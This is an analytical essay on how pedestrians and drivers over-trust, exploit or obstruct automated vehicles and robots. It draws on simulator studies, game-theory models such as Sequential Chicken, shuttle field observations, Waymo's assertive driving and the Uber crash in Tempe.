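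People have good reason to check less as a display becomes more accurate. If it is right 99% of the time, they meet a false signal about every five weeks, which reminds them why they check. At 99.99%, they can go ten years without a reminder. During that time, people who never check cross the road sooner than people who do, and nothing bad happens to them.

People may also stop checking long before they have enough evidence. The participants in Leeds had seen 18 correct signals in a row, but a display that is wrong one time in ten would produce such a run about 15% of the time. Their experience alone couldn't have shown that the display was safe to rely on. The researchers had also told them what the light meant, as the maker would presumably tell the public.

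Makers should still reduce errors. Frequent failures are a poor way to keep people alert, and Holländer and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became less sensitive to malfunctions as they experienced more of them. A sufficiently reliable display would protect people better than any realistic amount of checking. If one signal in a million were false, a woman who never checked would step out wrongly once in 1,000 years. The danger is greatest when a display is reliable enough that people stop checking, but not reliable enough to make up for the lost checks.

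### An evacuation robot and a Volvo

People over-trust machines outside traffic experiments too, and a recent failure doesn't always stop them. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes an experiment with a staged fire. A robot first led each participant to a room, and for half of them it did this badly. Then artificial smoke filled the hallway, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed towards an exit the participants hadn't used. All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left the way they came in. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

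People who had watched the robot fail minutes earlier still followed it, whereas the people in Leeds who were used to an early light took more care after one failure. The robot's followers may have thought that a machine made for emergencies could find the exits even if it was bad at finding a meeting room. They were also volunteers in a university building, and some may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. The experiment is good evidence that people will follow a machine under pressure, but weaker evidence that they would trust it with their lives.

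The Volvo case involved no signal. A video from the Dominican Republic, which spread online in May 2015, shows a Volvo XC60 reversing, then driving forward into people who stood in front of it, apparently expecting it to stop. A Volvo spokesman told the news site Fusion that the car didn't seem to have pedestrian detection, which cost extra. He said the driver's acceleration would probably have overridden the system anyway.

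If the people in the video did expect the car to stop, they were right that some Volvos could detect pedestrians but wrong to think this one could. Bystanders can't tell from outside which options an owner has paid for. The same problem affects a common proposal that all makers use one set of signals on their displays. Holländer and colleagues recommend this because it would leave people with less to learn. But people who had learned to trust a shared light on a very reliable car would probably trust it on a less reliable one too.

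### When the display and the car agree

Defenders of displays can fairly object that these experiments deliberately made the displays give wrong signals. A display seems to help when it works and matches the car's motion. In the 2026 experiment, people who waited until the car had visibly slowed started crossing after 6.4 seconds on average with the display and 7.0 seconds without it. They hesitated longer at night than by day only when there was no display. The display confirmed what these people had already seen, and they started sooner while still checking that the car was slowing.

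When a vehicle's display and its motion disagree, people don't always follow the display. Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, cite a 2020 study by Dey and colleagues in which people based their willingness to cross mainly on the car's movement. But in their own online experiment with 149 people, a light that falsely signalled yielding made people feel safer than a steady light or no light. The experiment collected only ratings, so it is weaker evidence than the results from the Leeds simulators.

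The objection is strongest for displays that confirm braking and weakest for displays that come on before it. In the 2020 experiment, people entered the road earliest when the light came on before the car began to brake. They saved time by acting before they could see the car braking, and this also put people in front of the car when the light was wrong. A maker that offers pedestrians this head start can't also count on them to check that the car is braking.

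Makers could reduce the conflict by lighting the display only once the car is braking. But people used to this later signal were just as likely to walk out at the first false one, and the flashing headlights in the 2024 experiment misled people even though the car was always braking when they flashed. Delaying the signal prevents only one kind of error, a signal from a car that isn't slowing at all, and it does so only if the display can't light unless the brakes are on.

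A car's braking can itself signal that it is yielding. Even without a display, people in the 2024 experiment could partly tell what the car was doing. While it was still approaching, they crossed in 21% of trials when it was yielding to them and 11% when it was slowing for the queue. According to Lau and colleagues, Dey's study found that gentle braking, at 2.4 metres per second squared from 45 metres away, could make crossing safer when combined with a display. A car that brakes this way from about 30 miles an hour, and stops five metres short of the pedestrian, takes roughly a second and a half longer than one that waits until it is halfway to the stopping point and brakes twice as hard. This delays the passengers slightly but gives people at the kerb longer to see that the car is stopping.

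## Do people take advantage of machines that always give way?

A driverless car that brakes early and gently shows people at the kerb that they can go first. In time, they may also go first when it is the car's turn. This would be exploitation, which means taking advantage of a machine because one expects it to give way or cooperate. People already take advantage of polite human drivers, so driverless cars add a new problem only if people treat them worse than they treat those drivers.

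### Playing for money against an AI

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) investigated why people cooperate less with machines than with each other. People might act selfishly to protect themselves from machines they expect to be selfish, or they might feel free to exploit machines they expect to cooperate. The researchers ran nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person played a single game with either an anonymous human or an AI.

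In the Trust game, two players move in turn. The first can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for herself and none for the first player. A point was worth two cents, so a selfish second player gained 60 cents and cost the first player $1.40.

Among second players, 75% of those who faced a human chose to share, compared with 34% of those who faced an AI. Distrust can't explain the gap, because second players knew when they chose that the other side had already cooperated. They had also expected humans (79%) and AIs (83%) to cooperate about equally often. First players, who had no chance to exploit anyone, trusted the AI (78%) about as readily as they trusted a human (74%).

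The other games varied the temptation to be selfish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same moment, and each earns most by being selfish while the other cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points instead of 100.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
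| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% |

People treated the machine worse when they could make money that way. The small gap in the Stag Hunt wasn't statistically significant, which suggests that they weren't mainly trying to beat the machine.

Karpus and colleagues designed the last game, Reciprocity, to test how people respond to kindness. The partner lets the participant decide the outcome, with no chance of earning more by doing so, and the participant then either splits the money equally or keeps all of it. Most people who played with the AI kept all the money, and they felt less guilty about this than people who had done the same to a human.

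"Exploitation" may be too harsh a word for some of this behavior. A second player who takes 100 points from a human leaves that person $1.40 poorer, but taking them from an AI leaves no one poorer, so keeping the money could be reasonable. The researchers partly tested this by telling some later participants that the AI earned money for an institution. These participants still exploited the AI in the Trust game. In Chicken, they cooperated more than earlier participants had, which the researchers attributed partly to less exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic.

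The machines in these games played on behalf of an institution, not an individual such as a passenger who is late for work. Other research has found that people share more with a computer when they know that its winnings go to a particular person. Drivers may therefore be more willing to let in a robotaxi with a visible passenger than an empty one, but these games didn't test that.

### Japan and the United States

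*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports Trust game and Prisoner's Dilemma experiments with 600 people in Japan, using a translation of the original instructions. It compares the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games. In Japan, 66% of second players in the Trust game shared with a human and 56% with an AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI.

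The paper describes exploitation as absent in Japan, but the data don't support a claim that strong. The researchers calculated that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they observed. If the true rate of sharing with humans in the Trust game was 66%, their confidence interval is consistent with a rate of sharing with AI from about 39% to 71%. There is better evidence that the effect is weaker in Japan than in the United States. That difference was statistically significant in the Trust game, though not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

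The gap in the Trust game was 41 percentage points in one rich country that builds a lot of robots and 10 in another, which casts doubt on the idea that exploiting machines is simply human nature. Guilt may be part of the reason for the difference. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. But people who feel guilty may differ in other ways, and the researchers suggest that Japanese participants may have worried more about their reputation or thought more about a human who stood to gain from the AI's success.

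The results also do not divide neatly into East and West. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle than one with a human driver. They also suggest that, if the games are a good guide to traffic, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York. Players in the United States often exploited machines in the games, but exploitation has not kept robotaxis out of American cities.

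### What the games leave out

The second player in the Trust game knows that the AI has cooperated and exactly what she will earn by betraying it. A pedestrian has to guess whether the car has seen her. Stepping out would save her a few seconds, but she could be badly hurt if she has guessed wrong. Fear of injury could stop many people who would take 60 cents from a computer.

The players were also anonymous and met only once. On a street, other people are watching, the car has cameras, and a commuter may meet cars from the same fleet every morning. Over time she could learn that the cars always stop for her, or get so used to them that she treats them like any other traffic. Law and local habit also usually determine who goes first on a street, whereas the games had no rule against taking the money.

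The experiments are therefore good evidence that many Americans have fewer scruples about machines than about people. They don't show how often people act on this difference in traffic.

### Counting it on the street

Before driverless taxis were common, Mercedes and Volvo worried that other road users might bully cars that were obviously automated. *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) looked for such behaviour in about 22 hours of video from small driverless shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. The shuttles travelled at 7 to 14 kilometres an hour through busy town centres.

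Of the 516 interactions the researchers classified, five involved someone "testing" the shuttle. In Trikala, two middle-aged men jumped out on separate occasions to see whether it would stop, and a teenage girl stuck out her leg as it approached. In La Rochelle, two teenage boys ran back and forth in front of it, and the fifth case involved a man who seemed to be communicating with the operator on board.

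That is about one interaction in 100. Because there were only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. The risk in any one encounter is low, but Madigan and colleagues point out that the rate amounts to a test roughly every five hours, or about two in a shuttle's ten-hour day.

A larger study in Oslo found a similarly low rate. For *Interact or counteract?* (2022), De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues filmed two shuttles at five places along a waterfront route between May and November 2019. Among several thousand interactions, they counted 21 in which a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider behaved in an "ignorant or aggressive" way. Some people deliberately stepped in front of a shuttle, and some cyclists rode straight at one and swerved late. But in about 200 face-to-face meetings in shared spaces, pedestrians moved out of the shuttle's way more than 90% of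 the time.

The low rates around the Oslo shuttles don't show how people would treat a car that reliably stops and has nobody at the wheel. The shuttles failed to yield in 26% and 50% of interactions at two pedestrian crossings, and when turning right they cut in front of cyclists in 38% of interactions. People who stepped out believing that a shuttle would always stop would often have been wrong. The shuttles also had a steward on board, which may have discouraged bad behaviour.

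The researchers found very little sign that behaviour changed over the months. In related interviews, Oslo cyclists reported becoming less considerate towards the shuttles, but pedestrians didn't, and neither group did in Kongsberg, another Norwegian city with a shuttle.

Both counts also depend on what the researchers could see. They can easily classify someone who jumps in front of a shuttle and waits for it to brake, but someone who crosses because she expects it to stop looks like anyone else crossing the road. In La Rochelle and Trikala, people or vehicles crossed ahead of the shuttle 186 times, and the video can't show how many of them would have waited for a human driver.

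### Saving time

Exploiting machines to save time is probably the most common kind of exploitation and the hardest to identify. The games also come closest to measuring this kind, because the selfish player gets more of something she wants and has no particular interest in the machine.

In *Video observation of encounters between the automated shuttles*, Pokorny and colleagues (2021) found that some road users at one location in Oslo took advantage of the shuttles' cautious driving. In slides about a shuttle in Hebekk, also in Norway, Pokorny reports that car drivers failed to give way to the shuttle in half of the situations at junctions where they should have. He thinks they were probably exploiting its low speed and strict, defensive driving.

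To interpret the figure of one half, we need to know how the same drivers treat ordinary cars. Drivers also often fail to give way to people. When De Ceunynck and colleagues watched ordinary traffic at their two Oslo crossings, drivers failed to yield to pedestrians in 31% and 50% of cases. The drivers in Hebekk may have been taking advantage of a machine that always gives way, or they may have treated it much as they treat everyone.

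Robotaxi passengers have noticed something similar. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities. A man who had ridden in Guangzhou said that the car wouldn't compete for a lane and that "other cars dare to cut in front of it". He wouldn't choose one if he were in a hurry. A woman who had ridden in Wuhan described constant hard braking as other drivers changed lanes or overtook.

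These passengers could see other cars cutting in, but not why the drivers did it. According to *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024), as many as 20.6% of all cut-ins in Shanghai are so close that the cars would collide within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. That figure isn't specific to driverless cars. A cautious car leaves a longer gap ahead. At 30 miles an hour, a two-second gap is about 27 metres, plenty of room for another car whether or not its driver has noticed that no one is at the wheel.

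The remedy depends on why drivers cut in. If they do it because of the gap, hiding the sensors or the company's logo would not stop them. If they cut in because they recognise a robotaxi and know it will brake, making the car look ordinary could help, though pedestrians would then lose a clue to how it is likely to behave.

### Curiosity and fun

The men who jumped in front of the shuttle in Trikala wanted to see what it would do, not to save time. Many of the children who met a humanlike robot called Robovie in a shopping centre in Osaka wanted the same. According to Elektor Magazine's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children*, children surrounded it so that it couldn't leave, covered its sensors, called it names, and sometimes kicked it or bent its joints. When researchers asked some of them why, 35% said they did it for enjoyment, 22% out of curiosity, and 17% because they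 were following others.

The interviews complicate the idea that people mistreat machines because they think machines have no feelings. The researchers got usable answers from 23 children aged five to nine. Most thought the robot was humanlike, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing to it. This may make the robot more interesting to a child who wants a reaction from tormenting it. But the sample is small, and young children's behaviour towards a slow robot is weak evidence of how adults treat a car.

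Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, tried changing the robot's behaviour instead of the children's. They combined a statistical model of when abuse was likely with a simulation of how people move, so that the robot could leave before the abuse started. This reduced abuse in a real shopping centre. The approach suits a robot that can patrol somewhere else, but not a taxi that has to take a passenger to her destination.

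Curiosity should fade as machines become familiar, though it doesn't always. Madigan and colleagues note that many people in their videos would have met the shuttle only once or twice. But the operator in Oslo told De Ceunynck and colleagues about a cyclist who, for some time, rode close past the shuttle almost every day to force it to stop.

### Protest and crime

People also block robotaxis in protest. In the summer of 2023, activists who opposed the spread of robotaxis in San Francisco disabled them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This was exploitation, since it worked only because the cars were programmed to stop when something was wrong. But the activists gained no time or money, and they would have had no reason to do it to an ordinary taxi. Making the cars drive more boldly wouldn't address their objection, and could well strengthen it.

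The way self-driving cars stop for people only partly explains the attacks on them. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed and burned an empty Waymo car during Lunar New Year celebrations. In June 2025, people set fire to several more during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. A car that stops for people is easier to surround, but people burn parked cars as well. The motives in a crowd are also hard to separate, since one person may be angry at technology companies and another may just enjoy the fire.

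Blocking a car is most serious when the target is someone inside it. In September 2024, a woman in San Francisco posted a video of two men standing in front of her Waymo and asking for her phone number. The car stayed where it was, and she couldn't drive it. A human driver wouldn't have run the men over either, but he could have reversed, steered around them or told them to move. The car is designed to avoid hitting people, which protects pedestrians but also allowed these two to trap its passenger.

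Some of the people Deng and He interviewed felt safer without a driver, partly because there was less risk of a conflict with him. But help may be hard to find when the trouble comes from outside the car. On one of the researchers' own rides, the car began to travel abnormally slowly, and the frightened researcher couldn't find an emergency button. She eventually reached customer service through a phone icon on the screen, and a remote driver stopped the car, whereas a passenger whose car is blocked by strangers needs someone who can get it moving again.

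Videos and news reports show that such things happen, but not how often. Suppose that people deliberately trapped a passenger on one ride in every 100,000. At Waymo's 51,000 or so rides a day in California, that would mean a case about every two days, enough for a steady supply of alarming videos. Yet someone who took two rides a day would be trapped about once every 137 years on average. To show that robotaxis make harassment worse, researchers would also have to find that it is more common in them than in taxis with human drivers, counting harassment by the drivers themselves.

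## Must a machine be a little threatening to make progress?

People seldom take advantage of driverless cars' caution today, but that could change if everyone learned that the cars always stop. A robot that yields to everyone makes little or no progress among people, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

A robot can freeze without anyone exploiting it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes robots that stop in packed places such as canteens and train stations. Better software helps. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that predicts where people are walking, works out where the robot would get stuck or be in the way, and steers it around that zone. In difficult indoor tests, the robot froze over 80% less often than with earlier methods.

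A small robot in a wide hall can steer around people, but a car in a traffic lane usually has no room to do so. If pedestrians have learned that the car always gives way, better prediction only lets it detect sooner that they are about to step out.

### Crosswalk chicken

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In a blog post about the work, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, observes that pedestrians on most streets give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. If software replaces that driver, people can cross whenever they like, provided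 the car has room to brake. The paper, as quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, compares the passenger's trip to a drive among crowds of unsupervised five-year-olds.

A simple inequality captures the argument. Suppose that waiting costs a pedestrian $d$ seconds, and that being hit would be as bad for her as losing $C$ seconds. If the chance that the car doesn't yield is $p$, stepping out costs her $p \times C$ on average. She steps out when

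$$p \times C < d$$

If the wait is 10 seconds and being hit is as bad as losing 1,000,000 seconds, any risk $p$ above 1 in 100,000 will keep her at the kerb. A million seconds is about eleven and a half days, which is surely too little for a crash that could kill her. If she thinks being hit is as bad as losing three years, a risk of roughly 1 in 10 million is enough to keep her there.

A car can easily pose a risk this small without anyone programming it to. If someone steps out ten metres in front of a car going 30 miles an hour, the car will hit her however hard it brakes. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the street from between two stopped vehicles. It had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, according to the company's account in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. So Millard-Ball's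 pedestrians can cross with impunity only if they are far enough ahead of the car for it to stop, and they have to trust its sensors and brakes.

The pedestrian also stays at the kerb because of what she believes $p$ to be. She can't learn from experience whether the risk is 1 in 100,000, because at ten crossings a day she would need 27 years to make 100,000 crossings, so she will go by what she has heard. A maker that deliberately programmed in such a risk would therefore have to tell the public about it, or the risk would hurt people without deterring anyone.

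### Sequential Chicken

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a pedestrian who decides whether to cross, after which the car either brakes or keeps going. The game can be solved backwards, starting from the car's choice. Once she is in the road, a car whose designers care about her life will brake. She knows this, so she crosses. A threat to keep going wouldn't deter her, because braking would still be the better choice once she was in the road.

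In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) instead let the pedestrian and the car decide repeatedly as they approach each other. Their model, Sequential Chicken, divides each path into squares and time into turns. On every turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Neither can steer, signal or stop. Both do better by getting through quickly, but both suffer a large loss if they reach the crossing point together.

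Suppose the car and the pedestrian are each six squares away. If both go fast, each will be four squares away, and if both go slow, five. Either way they are still level and heading for a collision. But if the car goes slow while the pedestrian goes fast, she is ahead, and from then on the car lets her pass first.

Let $v_{y,x}$ be what the two can expect when the car is $y$ squares away and the pedestrian $x$. Then

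$$v_{y,x} = \text{value}\begin{bmatrix} v_{y-1,\,x-1} & v_{y-1,\,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,\,x-1} & v_{y-2,\,x-2} \end{bmatrix}$$

Each entry is the position after one combination of choices. The value of the table is what the players get at its Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. A computer starts from the final positions, where someone has got through or both have crashed, and works backwards.

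In the solution, both players choose partly at random, because if the pedestrian could be sure that the car would slow down, she would always go fast. At a distance, each has only a small chance of slowing on any turn. The chance rises towards one half as they get close, because two players who both slow down are still level. By the end, one of them has almost certainly given way, but a small chance of a collision remains, which gives each a reason to yield.

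That remaining chance depends heavily on the rule against stopping, which the researchers adopted to keep the game from going on forever. Real cars can stop, and a model in which neither party will stop doesn't imply that designers should build cars that won't stop.

The party with less to lose from a crash goes first more often. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, conclude that buying a heavy SUV can be rational for people in a hurry, since others will get out of its way. They suggest taxing such vehicles to prevent an arms race. Robotaxi companies would have the same incentive to make their cars look intimidating.

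### A trial at half a mile an hour

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of the model with a real vehicle. Each of 27 people made 20 crossings in front of a small one-person vehicle whose software chose its speed by playing Sequential Chicken. For safety, the vehicle couldn't go faster than 0.2 metres per second, or about half a mile an hour. Participants had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion.

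The researchers had removed pedestrians from the images that the vehicle's ordinary obstacle avoidance uses, so only the experimenter riding in it could prevent a collision. He held down a handle throughout, and releasing it cut the power.

The pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide in 572 of 5,773 recorded moments, and the pedestrian ended up going first in 57% of these. This figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after the pedestrian had won and farther away after she had lost, which pushes the results towards an even split.

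The model fitted people's behaviour best when it treated a crash as equivalent to a three-second delay. Taken literally, this means that someone would step in front of a vehicle certain to hit them to avoid a ten-second wait. Soni and Fox suggest that participants trusted the experimenter to stop in time, or that they were avoiding the discomfort of a near miss as well as a collision. A collision at half a mile an hour would also not hurt much. Camara and Fox describe earlier experiments in which the estimate varied with the setting. It was about three seconds when pairs of people walked towards each other in a laboratory, and almost unlimited when people encountered a car in virtual reality.

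The experimenter had to make three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The people involved all said they had been testing him on purpose and would have been less aggressive without him there. This is modest but direct support for Millard-Ball, since a few people pushed harder because they knew something would stop the vehicle.

The trial shows that the software can run on a real vehicle, and that people become more likely to give way as they get closer, roughly as the model predicts, except in the last metre. It can't show that the threat made them give way, because nobody faced a vehicle that always yielded. Pedestrians in Oslo moved aside for a slow shuttle more than 90% of the time without that threat. The trial also can't show what people would do in front of a car at 30 miles an hour, where a mistake could kill them.

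### Risking a collision on purpose

Camara and Fox themselves call it unethical to program a car to provoke an occasional crash. They add that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who didn't move faced some chance of injury. The strongest support came from Charles Fox, an author of all three papers on Sequential Chicken, who compared the idea to nuclear deterrence, in which a threat works although almost no one ever carries it out. The commissions reported that about 60 of the 125 people and organisations who responded were strongly opposed, while about 30 argued in favour, mostly with restrictions.

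Even a tiny risk adds up across a fleet. Waymo gives about 51,000 rides a day in California. If people stepped out in front of its cars twice a ride on average, and the cars failed to yield once in 100,000 times, about one person a day would step in front of a car that didn't yield. Deterrence would reduce the number who step out, but some people won't have heard of the risk, and others, such as a toddler who falls over in a crosswalk, can't respond to it.

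Supporters can fairly reply, as the driverless-car company FiveAI did to the commissions, that people who step in front of human drivers already risk injury, so they should not expect a machine to pose no risk. But the ordinary danger of traffic is a side effect of travel, whereas a programmed threat requires a car to keep going when it could have stopped, so that other people will be afraid of it.

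Another respondent, Apollo Vehicle Safety, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately letting the car touch someone. This seems right. Human drivers creep forward all the time to show that they want to go next. A self-driving car can do the same without putting people in danger if it moves at a crawl and stops short of everyone.

Camara and Fox's proposed substitute goes further. The car would make over-assertive pedestrians uncomfortable by intruding on their personal space, which by a common estimate extends about 1.2 metres from the body. Being crowded is much less bad than being hit, so the car would have to do it much more often. If a pedestrian would wait 20 seconds to avoid being crowded, and letting the car go first takes 10, the same inequality requires the car to crowd her at least half the times she steps out. If she would wait less than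 10 seconds to avoid it, crowding her every time wouldn't be enough to deter her.

The car would also have to be going slowly. With a reaction time of a tenth of a second and hard braking on a dry road, it can stop within 1.2 metres only if it is travelling below about 8 miles an hour. The method might work for delivery robots or in car parks, but a car that tried it at ordinary street speeds would risk an actual collision. Camara and Fox acknowledge that frightening people who have done nothing wrong is a strange thing for an engineer to design, and compare it to a Facebook experiment that deliberately made some users sad and drew wide criticism in 2014.

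### Fines, traffic lights and slower cars

Fines could replace the threat of injury. If a pedestrian values her time at $20 an hour, a $100 fine equals five hours of her time, or 18,000 seconds. She will wait 10 seconds to avoid it if the chance of being fined is above 1 in 1,800. Driverless cars already carry cameras that could record offenders, and several respondents to the British consultation proposed making it a crime to obstruct the cars. This would clearly shift the burden onto pedestrians, who would have to give up crossing where they like so that the cars could keep moving. A group of officials who manage public rights of way also pointed out that most country roads in Britain have no pavement, so people there have to walk in the road.

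Millard-Ball considers three possible futures. The first has fences and jaywalking enforcement. In the second, planners reserve busy centres for pedestrians, and cars drop their passengers at the edge. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes the third, in which people keep driving themselves because a driverless car takes too long and a human driver can still win a game of chicken with pedestrians.

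How long it would take depends on the number of people crossing. Suppose they arrive at random, at an average of $q$ a second, and never wait for the car, which needs a gap of $\tau$ seconds to get through. Its average wait is

$$\frac{e^{q\tau} - q\tau - 1}{q}$$

With a gap of four seconds, the waits are as follows.

| People arriving | Average wait for the car |
|---|---|
| One every 30 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
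| One every 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| One a second | 50 seconds |
| Two a second | 25 minutes |

So even if every pedestrian took advantage of the car, it would lose almost no time on most streets, but it would get stuck outside a stadium or on a packed shopping street. Real waits would probably be shorter, because people often cross in groups and leave longer gaps between groups.

Fox told the law commissions that a vehicle must be able to make a credible threat "in order to make any progress at all". The table suggests this is true only in crowds, where a traffic light lets people and cars take turns without threats. Lawyers who answered the consultation suggested routing the cars around crowds. Lights make pedestrians wait and detours make passengers late, but both do far less harm than a policy of sometimes not stopping.

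### Waymo's cars get bolder

Waymo's robotaxis don't yield to everyone, so their success doesn't prove that a car which did could still get around San Francisco. In the crosswalk tests that Geoffrey Fowler described in The Washington Post in December 2024, he stepped off the kerb and then stopped to see what the cars would do. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he tried this more than 20 times and the cars stopped about three times in ten. The road had a 35-mile-an-hour limit, and many human drivers appear to have driven through as well, as Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* points out.

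Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward motion. It said they also account for other vehicles' speed and distance, and might not stop if the cars alongside aren't yielding. This makes some sense. Fowler took one step and stood still, as someone who has decided to wait also does, and a car that stops in one lane can draw a pedestrian into the path of a car in the next.

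Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Waymo's cars should stop conspicuously to encourage other drivers to do the same. Fowler argued that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts. He also found that he could make the cars stop by darting into the street. If that is generally true, the cars reward reckless pedestrians and make careful ones wait. But he tested only one crosswalk, and some friends had found the cars too careful on quiet streets.

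A year later, Waymo said openly that it had been making its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, told Bindley (2025) in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Waymo's cars had begun to drive around stopped delivery trucks, even across a double yellow line. One pedestrian said that a Waymo had started to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing.

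A car can take its turn promptly and still brake for anyone in its way, so assertive driving doesn't mean that Waymo programs its cars to risk hitting people. But pedestrians can't tell a car that is moving assertively from one that might not stop, so assertive driving probably makes them more cautious even if the danger is unchanged. It may also leave a smaller safety margin when something unexpected happens.

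A dispute in August 2026 shows how differently a bystander and an operator can see the same manoeuvre. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that a two-year-old fell in a San Francisco crosswalk just as a Waymo was moving off from a stop sign. Her father pushed her stroller between her and the car, and the car stopped about 13 feet away. He believed it could easily have killed her. Waymo said its sensors had detected them both and the car had stopped before he stepped in. The father had seen the car's display signal that it was yielding, but understandably didn't wait to see whether it would.

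A car that yields can be hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, and in six of them another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports a similar crash in August 2026. Waymo said its car was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver behind for following too closely. These crashes are a reason to brake early and gently, which gives drivers behind more warning.

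In 2026, people complained both that Waymo's cars failed to yield and that they stopped when they didn't need to. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of alleged incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians. Waymo answered that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes rules that, since July, have let police send the companies notices when their cars break traffic laws. Yet readers who wrote to Axios for *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still saw the cars freeze or overreact to minor obstacles. A car that stops for a minor obstacle has misjudged the obstacle, and making pedestrians more afraid of the car won't correct that.

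## What may a machine assume about the people around it?

A self-driving car has to choose its speed before the people nearby act, so its software must assume something about them, for instance that a woman standing at the kerb will stay there for the next second. If the car can't safely handle an assumption being wrong, that assumption imposes a duty on bystanders. A car that is safe only when people cross at crosswalks requires everyone to cross there, whether or not anyone has told them.

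### The crash in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct what the software did. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. A car travelling at 44 miles an hour can stop in about 125 feet if it responds within half a second and brakes hard.

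The software failed to predict where she was going. It classified objects as vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians or "other", and its predictions depended partly on that label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It also used an object's past movement, but discarded that history whenever the label changed.

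| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
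| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software relabeled her, it treated her as a new object that had not yet moved.

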